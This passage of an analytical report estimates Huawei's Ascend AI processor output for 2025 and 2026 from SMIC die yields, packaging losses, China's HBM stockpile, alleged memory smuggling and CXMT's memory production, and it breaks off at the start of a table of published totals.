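As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured yield for the Ascend 950. An analysis of unclear origin, reposted in the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, argues that SMIC has to raise the yield of its N+3 process to at least 50 percent for Huawei to mass-produce the chip. If that figure refers to the 950's 400 mm² die, SMIC would need a defect density of about 0.17 per cm², a third lower than in Epoch AI's example.

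### How much to believe

Only SMIC and Huawei can count the good dies, so a yield figure based on an actual count has to come from someone inside those companies or someone they have told. The Financial Times's sources apparently knew a good deal about Huawei's business, since they described production plans for 2025, gave a target yield of 60 percent and said the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time.

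Huawei had reasons to want the 40 percent figure published. Customers had complained about late deliveries. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs for 2024 but received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to Potkin. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting on 17 February 2025, one week before the newspaper's report, that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips. The figure may well have come from Huawei, or from people who had heard it there, but nobody has shown that it did.

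Low yield estimates deserve some suspicion too. Huawei could benefit if US officials believed export controls were working and saw no need to tighten them. Industry sources who speak to a Washington think tank may have their own interest in export policy.

Phone-chip yields offer a rough check on the large-die estimates. If 40 percent of SMIC's 665 mm² dies were perfect, its process would have 0.14 defects per cm², and the Poisson formula predicts that 83 percent of dies the size of the Kirin 9020 would work. With a 20 percent yield on the large die, the formula predicts 72 percent. CSIS's range for phone chips was 50 to 70 percent, so the 20 percent estimate fits better. But the large-die and phone-chip estimates both come from CSIS, and sources who were wrong about one could be wrong about the other.

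The 40 percent figure would also put SMIC's defect density not far above TSMC's 2020 level of 0.11. That would be impressive given SMIC's equipment problems, but not impossible.

Low yield alone doesn't make it implausible that SMIC was producing these chips. Potkin writes that advanced chips need yields of more than 70 percent to be commercially viable, but AI processors sell at high prices. SMIC charges up to 50 percent extra for its advanced processes. Adding 50 percent to CSET's 2020 estimate of $9,350 for a TSMC 7-nanometre wafer gives about $14,000, or roughly $880 per good die at a 20 percent yield. The two dies in a 910C would then cost about $1,750. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for a 950DT, so if Huawei can charge a similar price for a 910C, it can afford to discard most of its dies.

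SMIC's yields have probably changed since these reports. CSIS attributed the low yield partly to a shortage of inspection and measurement tools, which engineers use to find where defects arise. Tom's Hardware also cites a lack of spare parts and maintenance engineers. In the first quarter of 2025, SMIC took over tools bought by Huawei's Dongguan factory and two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun. CSIS expected yields to climb well above 20 percent as a result. A news article reposted on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, says Huawei has increased production since mid-2025 by working with SMIC on yield, but it gives no yield figure.

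If Cambricon's dies are about as large as Huawei's, its reported yield of 20 percent in late 2025 would suggest that SMIC's N+2 process had improved little since CSIS's report. According to TrendForce, Cambricon competes for capacity on N+2, the process Potkin names for the 910C. Cambricon could also be getting lower yields than Huawei on the same process, because a factory has to adjust production for each design and Huawei has the most influence over SMIC.

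SemiAnalysis used the heading "Good Yields" for SMIC's 7-nanometre process in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, written after Huawei launched the Mate 60 phone. In September 2025 it called yields on the same process poor, and gave the size of Huawei's Ascend chips as one reason. The two assessments may be consistent, because a defect density that is tolerable for phone chips can ruin most of the dies on a wafer of Ascends.

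The rumoured yield of 60 to 70 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process isn't worth including in an estimate. Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* repeats a post by Fixed Focus Digital, a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo, who named no source, product or die size. Without the die size, a yield of 65 percent could mean a process with many defects making tiny chips or one with very few making large chips. Another online tipster, Jukanlosreve, asked a contact in China, who said the figure was invented, but that contact is also anonymous, so the denial isn't strong evidence either. A better reason for discarding the claim is that nobody had found a 5-nanometre SMIC chip in a product at the time, and even N+3, which appeared later, falls well short of TSMC's 5-nanometre density.

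### Packaging yield

The main public figures for packaging yield are CSIS's 75 percent for the 910C, from industry sources in early 2025, and Epoch AI's assumed 80 percent. SemiAnalysis assumes that Huawei's suppliers have lower packaging yields than leading packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor.

A 910C package contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If the packager has the same chance of successfully attaching each of these ten parts, and one failure ruins the whole package, that chance must be about 97 percent to produce a yield of 75 percent.

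A 910B has one logic die and, with 16 GB stacks, only four stacks of memory. At the 910C's success rate per part, 87 percent of 910B packages would survive. Applying the 910C's 75 percent to every Ascend would therefore probably understate the older 910B's packaging yield. This calculation leaves out the warping and cracking that can occur in large packages, but including them would also favour the smaller 910B.

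### What the smaller dies in the 950 suggest

Huawei's design choices are indirect evidence about yield that, unlike the press figures, doesn't depend on an anonymous source. Epoch AI infers that Huawei shrank the logic dies, from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, to improve SMIC's yield.

The arithmetic supports this. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, compared with 80 of the larger ones. At 0.26 defects per cm², SMIC would get about 50 good small dies from a wafer, enough for 25 processors, or 14 good large dies, enough for seven. The processor count overstates the gain, because each 950 has less silicon and less computing power. But the area of good silicon per wafer would roughly double, from about 9,400 to 20,200 mm².

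A denser process doesn't explain the whole reduction. If Huawei had moved the 910B's die from N+2 to N+3 and everything on it had shrunk in line with the 22 percent gain in transistor density, the die would still cover about 545 mm². Huawei may also have moved some input-output circuits onto separate dies, which appear to sit on either side of the compute dies in the purported image of the 950PR. Taking those circuits off the compute dies would itself help yield.

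If SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, the newer process could have more defects than N+2, which would reduce the smaller die's advantage. But even if N+3 had 0.45 defects per cm², over 70 percent more than the 0.26 in Epoch AI's example, SMIC would get as much good silicon from a wafer as it would from the larger dies at the lower defect rate.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), arguing that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, with TSMC making the rest. McGuire's evidence is that both versions of the 950 have less computing power than the 910C.

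Based on SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, Huawei would have used at most about 2.8 million dies in 2024 and 2025, even if one package in five failed. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have covered that. Published teardowns have also found only TSMC dies.

However, Potkin's sources, CSIS's sources and SemiAnalysis all describe SMIC as making Ascend dies. If it made none, the yields they reported must have come from trial runs or been wrong. The late deliveries to ByteDance also fit better with a supply that depended partly on SMIC, since Potkin's sources blamed low yield for the 910B's delays, but a shortage of memory or packaging, or the timing of TSMC's shipments, could have delayed the same orders.

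Huawei would have had good reason to shrink the die whether SMIC's yield on the larger one was only 20 percent or SMIC had never made it in volume, so the change doesn't show how many 910 dies SMIC made. It is evidence against the more optimistic yield figures, because Huawei would have had less reason to give up so much computing power per processor if 40 percent of the 665 mm² dies were already perfect and it expected that to reach 60 percent.

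Production in 2026 may provide a better test of McGuire's argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough older memory for about 430,000 more 910Cs this year, which would take nearly 1.1 million logic dies after packaging losses. With the dies used in 2024 and 2025, the total would be at least 3.5 million, or 600,000 more than TSMC is thought to have supplied. If Huawei builds all those 910Cs and has found no other foreign source of dies, SMIC must have made a substantial number of them at some point.

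### How much the yield changes the total

In its baseline, SemiAnalysis allotted at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month to Ascend production. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 19.2 million dies a year before any losses. The table shows how many of those dies would work, and how many 910Cs Huawei could make from them at CSIS's packaging yield if it had enough memory.

| Die yield | Good dies a year | Finished 910Cs at 75 percent packaging yield |
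|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30 percent | 5.8 million | 2.2 million |
| 40 percent | 7.7 million | 2.9 million |

Each percentage point of die yield adds 192,000 working dies a year. Raising the packaging yield from 75 to 80 percent would add only about 7 percent to the number of finished processors, so the disagreement over die yield matters much more. At a 40 percent die yield, Huawei could get the same 3.8 million dies from 10,000 wafers a month, leaving the remaining wafers for phone chips or for Cambricon.

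Uncertainty about wafer output is at least as large as uncertainty about yield. Morgan Stanley, in an excerpt relayed by Wccftech, puts SMIC's 2025 output at about 7,000 AI chip wafers a month, mostly for Huawei. At the bank's 30 percent yield and 80 dies per wafer, that is about 2 million good dies a year, just over half of what 20,000 wafers a month would supply at a 20 percent yield.

The same 20,000 wafers would supply many more good dies if they were used for the 950's smaller die, about 12 million a year at 0.26 defects per cm². That is enough for 6 million processors before packaging losses. Huawei makes far fewer than that, and a shortage of memory is a likely reason. Even at the lowest yield in the table, the wafers would supply enough dies for 1.9 million 910Cs a year, which would need about 15 million HBM stacks, more than China's entire stockpile.

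## Estimating the memory stockpile and new memory supply

Unlike ordinary server memory, HBM can't be added to a 910C after packaging. Huawei could package the processor with fewer than its usual eight stacks, but each missing stack would remove an eighth of the chip's full memory capacity and bandwidth. That would hurt performance, because AI chips already spend a lot of time waiting for data (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*).

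SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year, instead of 805,000, if it had enough memory for every logic die. For 2026, it expected about 300,000 units of the 910C from Chinese memory alone, compared with more than 5 million if memory were not a constraint. The 5 million figure depends on SemiAnalysis's assumptions about SMIC, but even a tenth as many dies would be more than the memory supply could support.

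China's negotiating position supports the same conclusion. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese officials asked the United States during trade talks to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) also relays a Reuters report that Huawei's indicated price for a 950DT card rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan.

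### Counting the stockpile

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. Their sales to China would therefore account for almost all of its foreign HBM supply. The three companies don't publish those sales, so analysts estimate them from the companies' reported revenue, customs records and the accounts of memory distributors. *Chipbook Sample* (2026), an extract from a SemiAnalysis data product, covers HBM from Korea, memory exports from Taiwan and China, and Taiwanese inventories of DRAM, the type of memory die that HBM stacks contain.

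Most of these records give amounts of money, which an analyst has to convert into stacks:

> Stacks ≈ value of sales ÷ (gigabytes per stack × price per gigabyte)

The number of stacks inferred from a dollar value depends heavily on the assumed price. Grunewald and Akula write that Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion, in the last month before the controls took effect. For 16 GB stacks, $1 billion is about $9 per gigabyte. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, the same money would buy 4.2 million stacks. Customs records can also miss the final destination, since memory that Samsung ships to Taiwan may go on to China inside another product.

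In September 2025, SemiAnalysis put the total for the whole of China at 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced the controls, and 31 December, when companies had to start complying. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to win HBM orders from Western AI chip designers.

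SemiAnalysis says the controls covered memory more advanced than HBM2E, the generation that TechInsights found in the 910C. This is probably a mistake, because if HBM2E had stayed legal, Samsung would have had no reason to hurry and Huawei could have kept buying it, so there would be no fixed stockpile to count.

More than half of the 13 million stacks arrived in a single month, so the total depends heavily on the estimate for that month. There also seems to be no independent count of the total. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million. Grunewald and Akula reach 13 million by adding that month's 7 million stacks to the 6 million that Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company that designs its own AI chips, had already bought from Samsung. They attribute all 13 million to Samsung, whereas SemiAnalysis attributes 11.4 million to it.

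Accounts also differ on who owned the memory. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. Five months later SemiAnalysis attributed the same number to China as a whole. Both articles say the stock is enough for 1.6 million units of the 910C, which is 13 million divided by eight, with no allowance for failed packages. If 80 percent of packages survive, as Epoch AI assumes, the number of working processors falls to 1.3 million. At the 75 percent that CSIS reported, it is about 1.2 million.

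People in the industry separately told CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of its expected production, and that most of it came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies. They gave no number of stacks, and Huawei's production plan isn't public. For a rough estimate, we can assume Huawei expected to ship what SemiAnalysis estimates it shipped in 2025, which was 653,000 units of the 910C and about 152,000 other processors. If the others were 910Bs with four stacks each, the year's processors contained 5.8 million stacks, and Huawei would have needed about 7.3 million to allow for packaging losses. Under these assumptions, the CSIS account supports a stockpile of at least about 7 million stacks and doesn't rule out a much larger one.

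### How much was left for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remaining stockpile by subtracting the memory in the processors Huawei has already made. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, so a 910B with 64 GB uses four stacks and a 910C with 128 GB uses eight. It also assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages work.

| Step | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0 |
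| Huawei's 80 percent share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 working 910Bs (1.2 million ÷ 0.8) | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 working 910Cs (4.88 million ÷ 0.8) | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

That result is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. The table shows the effect of Huawei's share.

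| Huawei's share of the 13 million | Stacks left, in millions | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.5 | 150,000 |
| 80 percent | 2.8 | 280,000 |
| 90 percent | 4.1 | 410,000 |
| 100 percent | 5.4 | 540,000 |

The evidence for 80 percent is weak. Epoch AI uses the same share for smuggled memory and says it is in line with Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production. But that production share comes partly from estimates of how many processors Huawei makes, which the memory calculation is supposed to help establish. Other Chinese designers may also have stockpiled more or less memory than they used.

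Changing the other assumptions has a smaller but noticeable effect. With a packaging yield of 75 percent, Huawei would have had enough memory for 215,000 units instead of 280,000, partly because it would have wasted more in 2024 and 2025. Each million stacks added to or removed from the 13 million changes the result by 80,000 units.

A bigger problem is that the 13 million stacks may not all have been in storage at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis writes that China "procured" 13 million, which could mean everything it had bought up to then, including memory already inside processors. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used in processors made in late 2024 and 2025, about 910,000 units. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which leaves only about 110,000 units from 2024, while SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's shipments for the whole of 2024 at 507,000.

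The difference is about 400,000 units, most of them probably 910Bs. If their memory came from the same 13 million stacks, they used another 2 million, and Huawei began 2026 with enough for only 80,000 more 910Cs. If, in addition, Huawei's share was 70 percent, it would have run out of stacks during 2025. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis did expect China to run short by December.

### Inferring smuggling from company revenue

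The balance also leaves out any foreign memory that reached China after the controls. For example, Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor for Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese company that helps other firms design chips. Faraday had SPIL, a packaging company, mount the memory next to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die and then sent the product to China.

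The controls applied to HBM sold as separate stacks. A processor containing HBM could still go to China if its computing speed was below the US limit, so Patel and colleagues called these shipments technically legal. A Chinese buyer could then melt the solder and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suspected that the companies used weak solder with a low melting point to make this easy.

The public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which jumped just after the controls took effect. By September, SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal. It credited its own disclosures, made privately in January and later in public. Neither article quotes a response from CoAsia or Faraday, and the account of their conduct remains an allegation.

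Epoch AI turned the allegation into a quantity, using the revenue figures that both companies publish every month:

> Smuggled gigabytes = (actual revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15

Epoch AI then allocates 80 percent of the smuggled memory to Huawei. For 2025, Huawei's share is enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory during the year and saved the same amount of its stockpile, which raises the number of 910Cs Huawei could build in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. The smuggled memory for 2026 is enough for 80,000 units of the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

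Huawei needs 24 million GB of memory to make 150,000 working 910Cs at an 80 percent packaging yield. If that is 80 percent of what was smuggled, the total was 30 million GB, or $450 million in revenue at $15 per gigabyte. The same calculation for 2026 gives 12 million GB and $180 million.

Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, with good reason. Elsewhere it describes a price of $15 per gigabyte as very conservative, and Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors received $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean half as much memory, enough for 75,000 units of the 910C in 2025 instead of 150,000. However, resellers further along the chain would have taken a share, so the distributors may not have received the full grey-market price.

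Normal revenue is hard to define when memory prices change quickly. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM prices rose 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A distributor selling the same amount of ordinary memory as before would have reported much higher revenue, and Epoch AI's method could count the increase as smuggling. An analyst could also count the same memory twice, because a stack that CoAsia sold to Faraday, which then resold it to China, would appear in both companies' revenue.

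Another difficulty is that Patel and colleagues say CoAsia was shipping HBM2E, while Epoch AI assumes the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, two later generations. HBM2E suits the 910C but is too slow for the 950DT, so if Patel and colleagues are right, memory from this route couldn't have gone into the 80,000 units of the 950DT. If Epoch AI is right, the 950DT estimate makes sense but the 910C estimate becomes doubtful, because HBM3 has a different electrical interface from HBM2E and a processor designed for one generally can't use the other.

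The method can detect smuggling only if the company involved publishes frequent accounts and is already suspected. SemiAnalysis warned that there could be other sources. A private trader in a third country could have moved more memory than CoAsia and Faraday combined without appearing in this calculation.

### New memory from CXMT and XMC

Outsiders know more about CXMT than about most of Huawei's suppliers, because it had to publish its finances when it applied to sell shares in Shanghai. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, compared their estimates of its production with those filings. They believe that by the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafer starts for HBM.

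| End of year | CXMT's wafer starts per month for HBM |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

The filings are good evidence that CXMT sold very little HBM in 2025. About 99 percent of its roughly $8.6 billion in revenue came from ordinary DRAM for computers, servers and phones, which leaves at most about $86 million for HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that would be 5.7 million GB, enough for 45,000 units of the 910C before packaging losses. The true quantity could be larger if CXMT charged less, or if it made stacks in 2025 that it had not yet sold.

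The later figures are forecasts that depend partly on politics. CXMT currently makes more profit on ordinary DRAM than it would on HBM, because of the worldwide memory shortage. Its operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. CXMT has far more wafer capacity than it needs for this, but it has to install equipment that makes the vertical connections between stacked dies. SemiAnalysis expected it to get that equipment, partly from Japanese suppliers, and to have Chinese packaging companies do some of the stacking.

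XMC, also known as Wuhan Xinxin, is a sister company of China's largest maker of flash memory. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that XMC was working with Huawei to develop HBM. No public count of its output appears to exist. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75 percent of CXMT's. On those assumptions, XMC provides about 12 percent of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM, so even a large error about XMC wouldn't change the total much.

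Three forecasts for 2026 differ by more than a factor of four.

| Forecast | Stacks | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | About 2 million, CXMT only | 250,000 to 300,000 units of the 910C |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million, all Chinese makers | About 600,000, for all designers |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1.6 million, CXMT and XMC | 240,000 units of the 950DT with 96 GB |

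The stack count for Epoch AI is calculated from its other figures. Each 96 GB 950DT has four memory stacks, so producing 240,000 working units takes 1.2 million stacks at an 80 percent packaging yield. If Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, the two companies together must make about 1.6 million stacks.

Grunewald and Akula write that China will make 7 million "dies", but they must mean stacks. They assume that each processor uses eight stacks and that 70 percent of packaged chips work, so 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 working processors (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8). If they meant individual memory dies, with eight in each stack, China would have enough for fewer than 80,000.

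Grunewald and Akula's forecast of 7 million stacks may be so much higher than the other two because of how they treat CXMT's expansion. Suppose a memory die for HBM covers 120 mm². About 528 would fit on a wafer, enough for 66 stacks of eight. If 20 to 30 percent of that output is usable, each wafer supplies 13 to 20 stacks. Counting the gradual increase in production and Epoch AI's five-month delay, about 110,000 wafers could reach finished processors in 2026. They would supply 1.5 to 2.2 million stacks, close to the two lower forecasts. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would supply 4.8 to 7.1 million. Grunewald and Akula give no wafer figures, so the match with their forecast could be a coincidence.

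Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in October 2026 that CXMT's yield on HBM3E was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and one of the sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT did not comment.

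The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported at the end of August that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. The two reports are compatible if the August production was mainly for samples.

As with logic dies, "yield" could mean several things here. Reuters defines it as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, which could refer to single dies or finished stacks. If it refers to stacks of eight, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack, the success rate for each layer is the eighth root of the yield:

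> Success rate per layer = (stack yield)^(1/8)

The per-layer yield would be 82 to 86 percent at CXMT and about 96 percent at SK Hynix. At those rates, only 9 to 16 percent of CXMT's twelve-layer stacks would work. This fits Epoch AI's assumption that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB, in four eight-layer stacks of 24 GB, since the 144 GB version needs twelve-layer stacks. The 96 GB version does not appear to be a 144 GB one with a faulty stack switched off, a possibility Epoch AI also considered. Losing one of four 36 GB stacks would leave 108 GB and reduce the bandwidth from 4 to 3 terabytes per second, but Huawei lists both versions at 4.

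The Reuters report makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 units look optimistic for 2026. The 950DT needs memory at least as fast as HBM3. If CXMT is only beginning limited production of HBM3E around the end of the year, most of that memory will go into processors finished in 2027. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. The estimate can still be right if CXMT has been making HBM3 in volume during 2026, or if XMC has contributed much more than Epoch AI assumes, but neither has been publicly confirmed.

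Huawei may also get less than three quarters of CXMT's output. TrendForce, citing other outlets, reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, are testing CXMT's HBM3E. If Huawei received half of the output, Epoch AI's figure would fall to about 170,000 units. Epoch AI expects more competition and lowers Huawei's share to 65 percent by 2028.

### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis considered whether China could get around the HBM shortage by using slower memory such as LPDDR. It thought such memory was unsuitable for training leading language models with modern methods or for running them at scale. If so, counting HBM stacks is enough to set an upper limit on the number of useful AI processors. Ten days later Huawei announced the 950PR, a chip designed for prefill, where memory speed matters less.

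Huawei announced that the 950PR would use HBM developed in-house, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Huawei calls this memory HiBL 1.0, and its Atlas 350 card has 112 GB of it, Tom's Hardware reports. But TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory or how.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, based partly on the purported image of the chip and partly on supply. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of processors. The 950PR also has half the bandwidth of the 910C, though both have 128 GB of memory.

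The 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second isn't enough on its own to show whether the chip uses LPDDR or HBM. LPDDR5X, a recent version of LPDDR, carries about 8.5 gigabits per second on each data wire, so a chip would need about 1,500 wires to reach that bandwidth. That is a lot for LPDDR, since a single HBM stack has 1,024, but it is possible. Eight slow HBM stacks could also reach the same bandwidth.

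The Atlas 350's 112 GB of memory and 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth are both exactly seven eighths of the 950PR's full figures, which is a small clue to how the memory is arranged. The match would make sense if the processor has eight memory modules of 16 GB each and Huawei switches one off. Each module would run at 200 gigabytes per second, half the speed of an HBM2E stack in the 910C, but the modules could be either slow HBM stacks or groups of LPDDR dies.

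The two descriptions may be partly compatible. Epoch AI also suggests that CXMT could have designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows neither the HBM standard nor the LPDDR one. Huawei could call such a product its own HBM if it consisted of stacked dies. Prices don't help decide between the descriptions. The price of a 950PR card rose from around 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, but CXMT's average DRAM price rose by about 57 percent in the first quarter alone, so costs would have risen with either type of memory.

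Production estimates depend heavily on whether the 950PR uses HBM. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 units of the 950PR, half of all the Ascends it expects Huawei to make. At an 80 percent packaging yield, those units need 120 million GB of memory. Epoch AI's figures for CXMT and XMC imply only about 38 million GB of Chinese HBM for the year, some of it for other designers. If the 950PR does use HBM, either China makes several times more HBM than Epoch AI estimates, or Huawei is making far fewer 950PRs.

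If the memory is LPDDR, supply is hardly a constraint. CXMT's phone memory holds about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, according to Ahmad and Wagner's teardown, so a wafer completely covered in dies would hold about 2,650 gibibytes. If each wafer supplies 2,000 GB after losses from wasted edges and bad dies, CXMT would need 60,000 wafers for all 750,000 processors, about a week of its total production at the end of 2025. Phone and computer makers also want that memory, but Huawei could build several million 950PRs with less than a tenth of CXMT's annual output.

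The number of HBM stacks still caps how many 910Cs and 950DTs Huawei can make, but it no longer caps the total number of Ascends. Analysts have to estimate 950PR production from SMIC's wafers, its yield on the 400 mm² die, and packaging. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 instead comes from a Tom's Hardware report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship.

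## Combining the parts into yearly production and computing power

SemiAnalysis puts the 2025 total at 805,000 Ascends, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. Putting the public figures for dies and memory into the accounting identity gives a similar number.

### 2025: memory runs out before logic dies

The calculation starts with Huawei's stock of foreign parts, which consists of 2.9 million TSMC dies and 80 percent of China's 13 million HBM stacks. For simplicity, it treats all 507,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 as 910Bs, with one die and four stacks each. For 2025, it uses 653,000 units of the 910C and treats the other 152,000 Ascends as 910Bs, so the average unit contains 1.8 dies and 7.2 stacks. It also assumes that one package in five fails.

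| | Logic dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's foreign stock | 2.9 million | 10.4 million |
| Used in 2024 | −0.6 million | −2.5 million |
| Left for 2025 | 2.3 million | 7.9 million |
| Needed per working unit | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Units possible in 2025 | 1.0 million | 870,000 |

New Chinese production would have raised the logic limit much more than the memory limit. With the nearly 2.5 million dies that SemiAnalysis expected from SMIC that year, Huawei could have made about 2.1 million units. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses a SemiAnalysis projection of only 40,000 memory stacks from CXMT for 2025, enough for about 4,400 Ascends. Memory was therefore the tighter limit even if SMIC made no Ascend dies, though only by a small margin in that case. Adding Epoch AI's speculative estimate of smuggled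 memory would bring the memory limit up to about a million units as well.

The result is close to 805,000 partly because SemiAnalysis also supplied the stockpile, the 2024 shipments and the product mix. Epoch AI, which subtracts fewer 2024 processors from the stockpile, finds that Huawei ended 2025 with memory for another 280,000 units of the 910C. If so, something other than memory limited production that year, possibly packaging. People familiar with Huawei's plans said the difficulty of joining two dies in one processor partly explained the shortage, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Gulf News. They added that output had improved over the summer of 2025.

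### 2026, product by product

Huawei's 2026 processors use different kinds of memory, so an analyst has to estimate each processor separately, as Epoch AI does to reach its total of 1.5 million units. The table adds the number of logic dies each product would need, including packaging losses.

| Product | Units | Logic dies needed | Memory | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1.9 million | Probably a Chinese LPDDR-like type | Huawei's reported target |
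| 910C | 430,000 | 1.1 million | Stockpiled foreign HBM | Stacks left over |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 0.6 million | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Chinese HBM output |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 0.2 million | Smuggled HBM | Distributors' excess revenue |

SMIC could probably supply enough dies. The 950s would need about 4,500 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer, or about 9,400 at the higher defect density of 0.45 per cm². Huawei would also need about 600,000 large 910C dies beyond what it had left from TSMC, which would take another 3,300 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield. Even the higher total, about 12,700, is well below the 20,000 that SemiAnalysis allotted to Ascend.

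The figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is only Huawei's reported target, and neither wafers nor memory explains it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that samples went out in January and that full-scale shipments should follow in the second half of the year. In mid-September, Eric Xu still described the number of 950PRs on the market as not very large, according to 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). If most of the 750,000 had not shipped by then, Huawei had three and a half months left to deliver them. If it delivered half the target, the total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million units.

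Huawei's expected revenue also looks low for 1.5 million units. Its $12 billion works out to $8,000 per processor. A 950PR card cost around 60,000 yuan, or about $8,500, at the start of the year, and Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, the 950s would bring in nearly $13 billion, not counting the 910Cs. However, Huawei keeps some processors for its own cloud business, big customers may get discounts, and Huawei may not receive the money for late deliveries until 2027. The comparison suggests that 1.5 million is on the high side but can't rule it out.

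Known plans for the 950DT may already exceed the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, wants at least 160,000 of them for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). According to 芯智讯, Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards in September. If those are 950DTs and the two projects are separate, together they need about 416,000. Neither report gives a delivery schedule, so many of these chips may come from 2027 production.

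Huawei's other statements from autumn 2026 point to a continuing shortage. Xu said capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水：「它」規模縮水* (2026). Huawei also reduced the planned SuperPoD for its next processor, the Ascend 960, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited in the same article attributed the cut to limited capacity and memory, though a smaller system could also be easier to build and sell. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a 2026 total that accounts for these statements.

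### The published totals

The US government gave the lowest prominent figure for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing on 12 June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). McGuire compares that number with a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from sources familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

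| Estimate | Published | Source | Method | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For 2025** | | | | |
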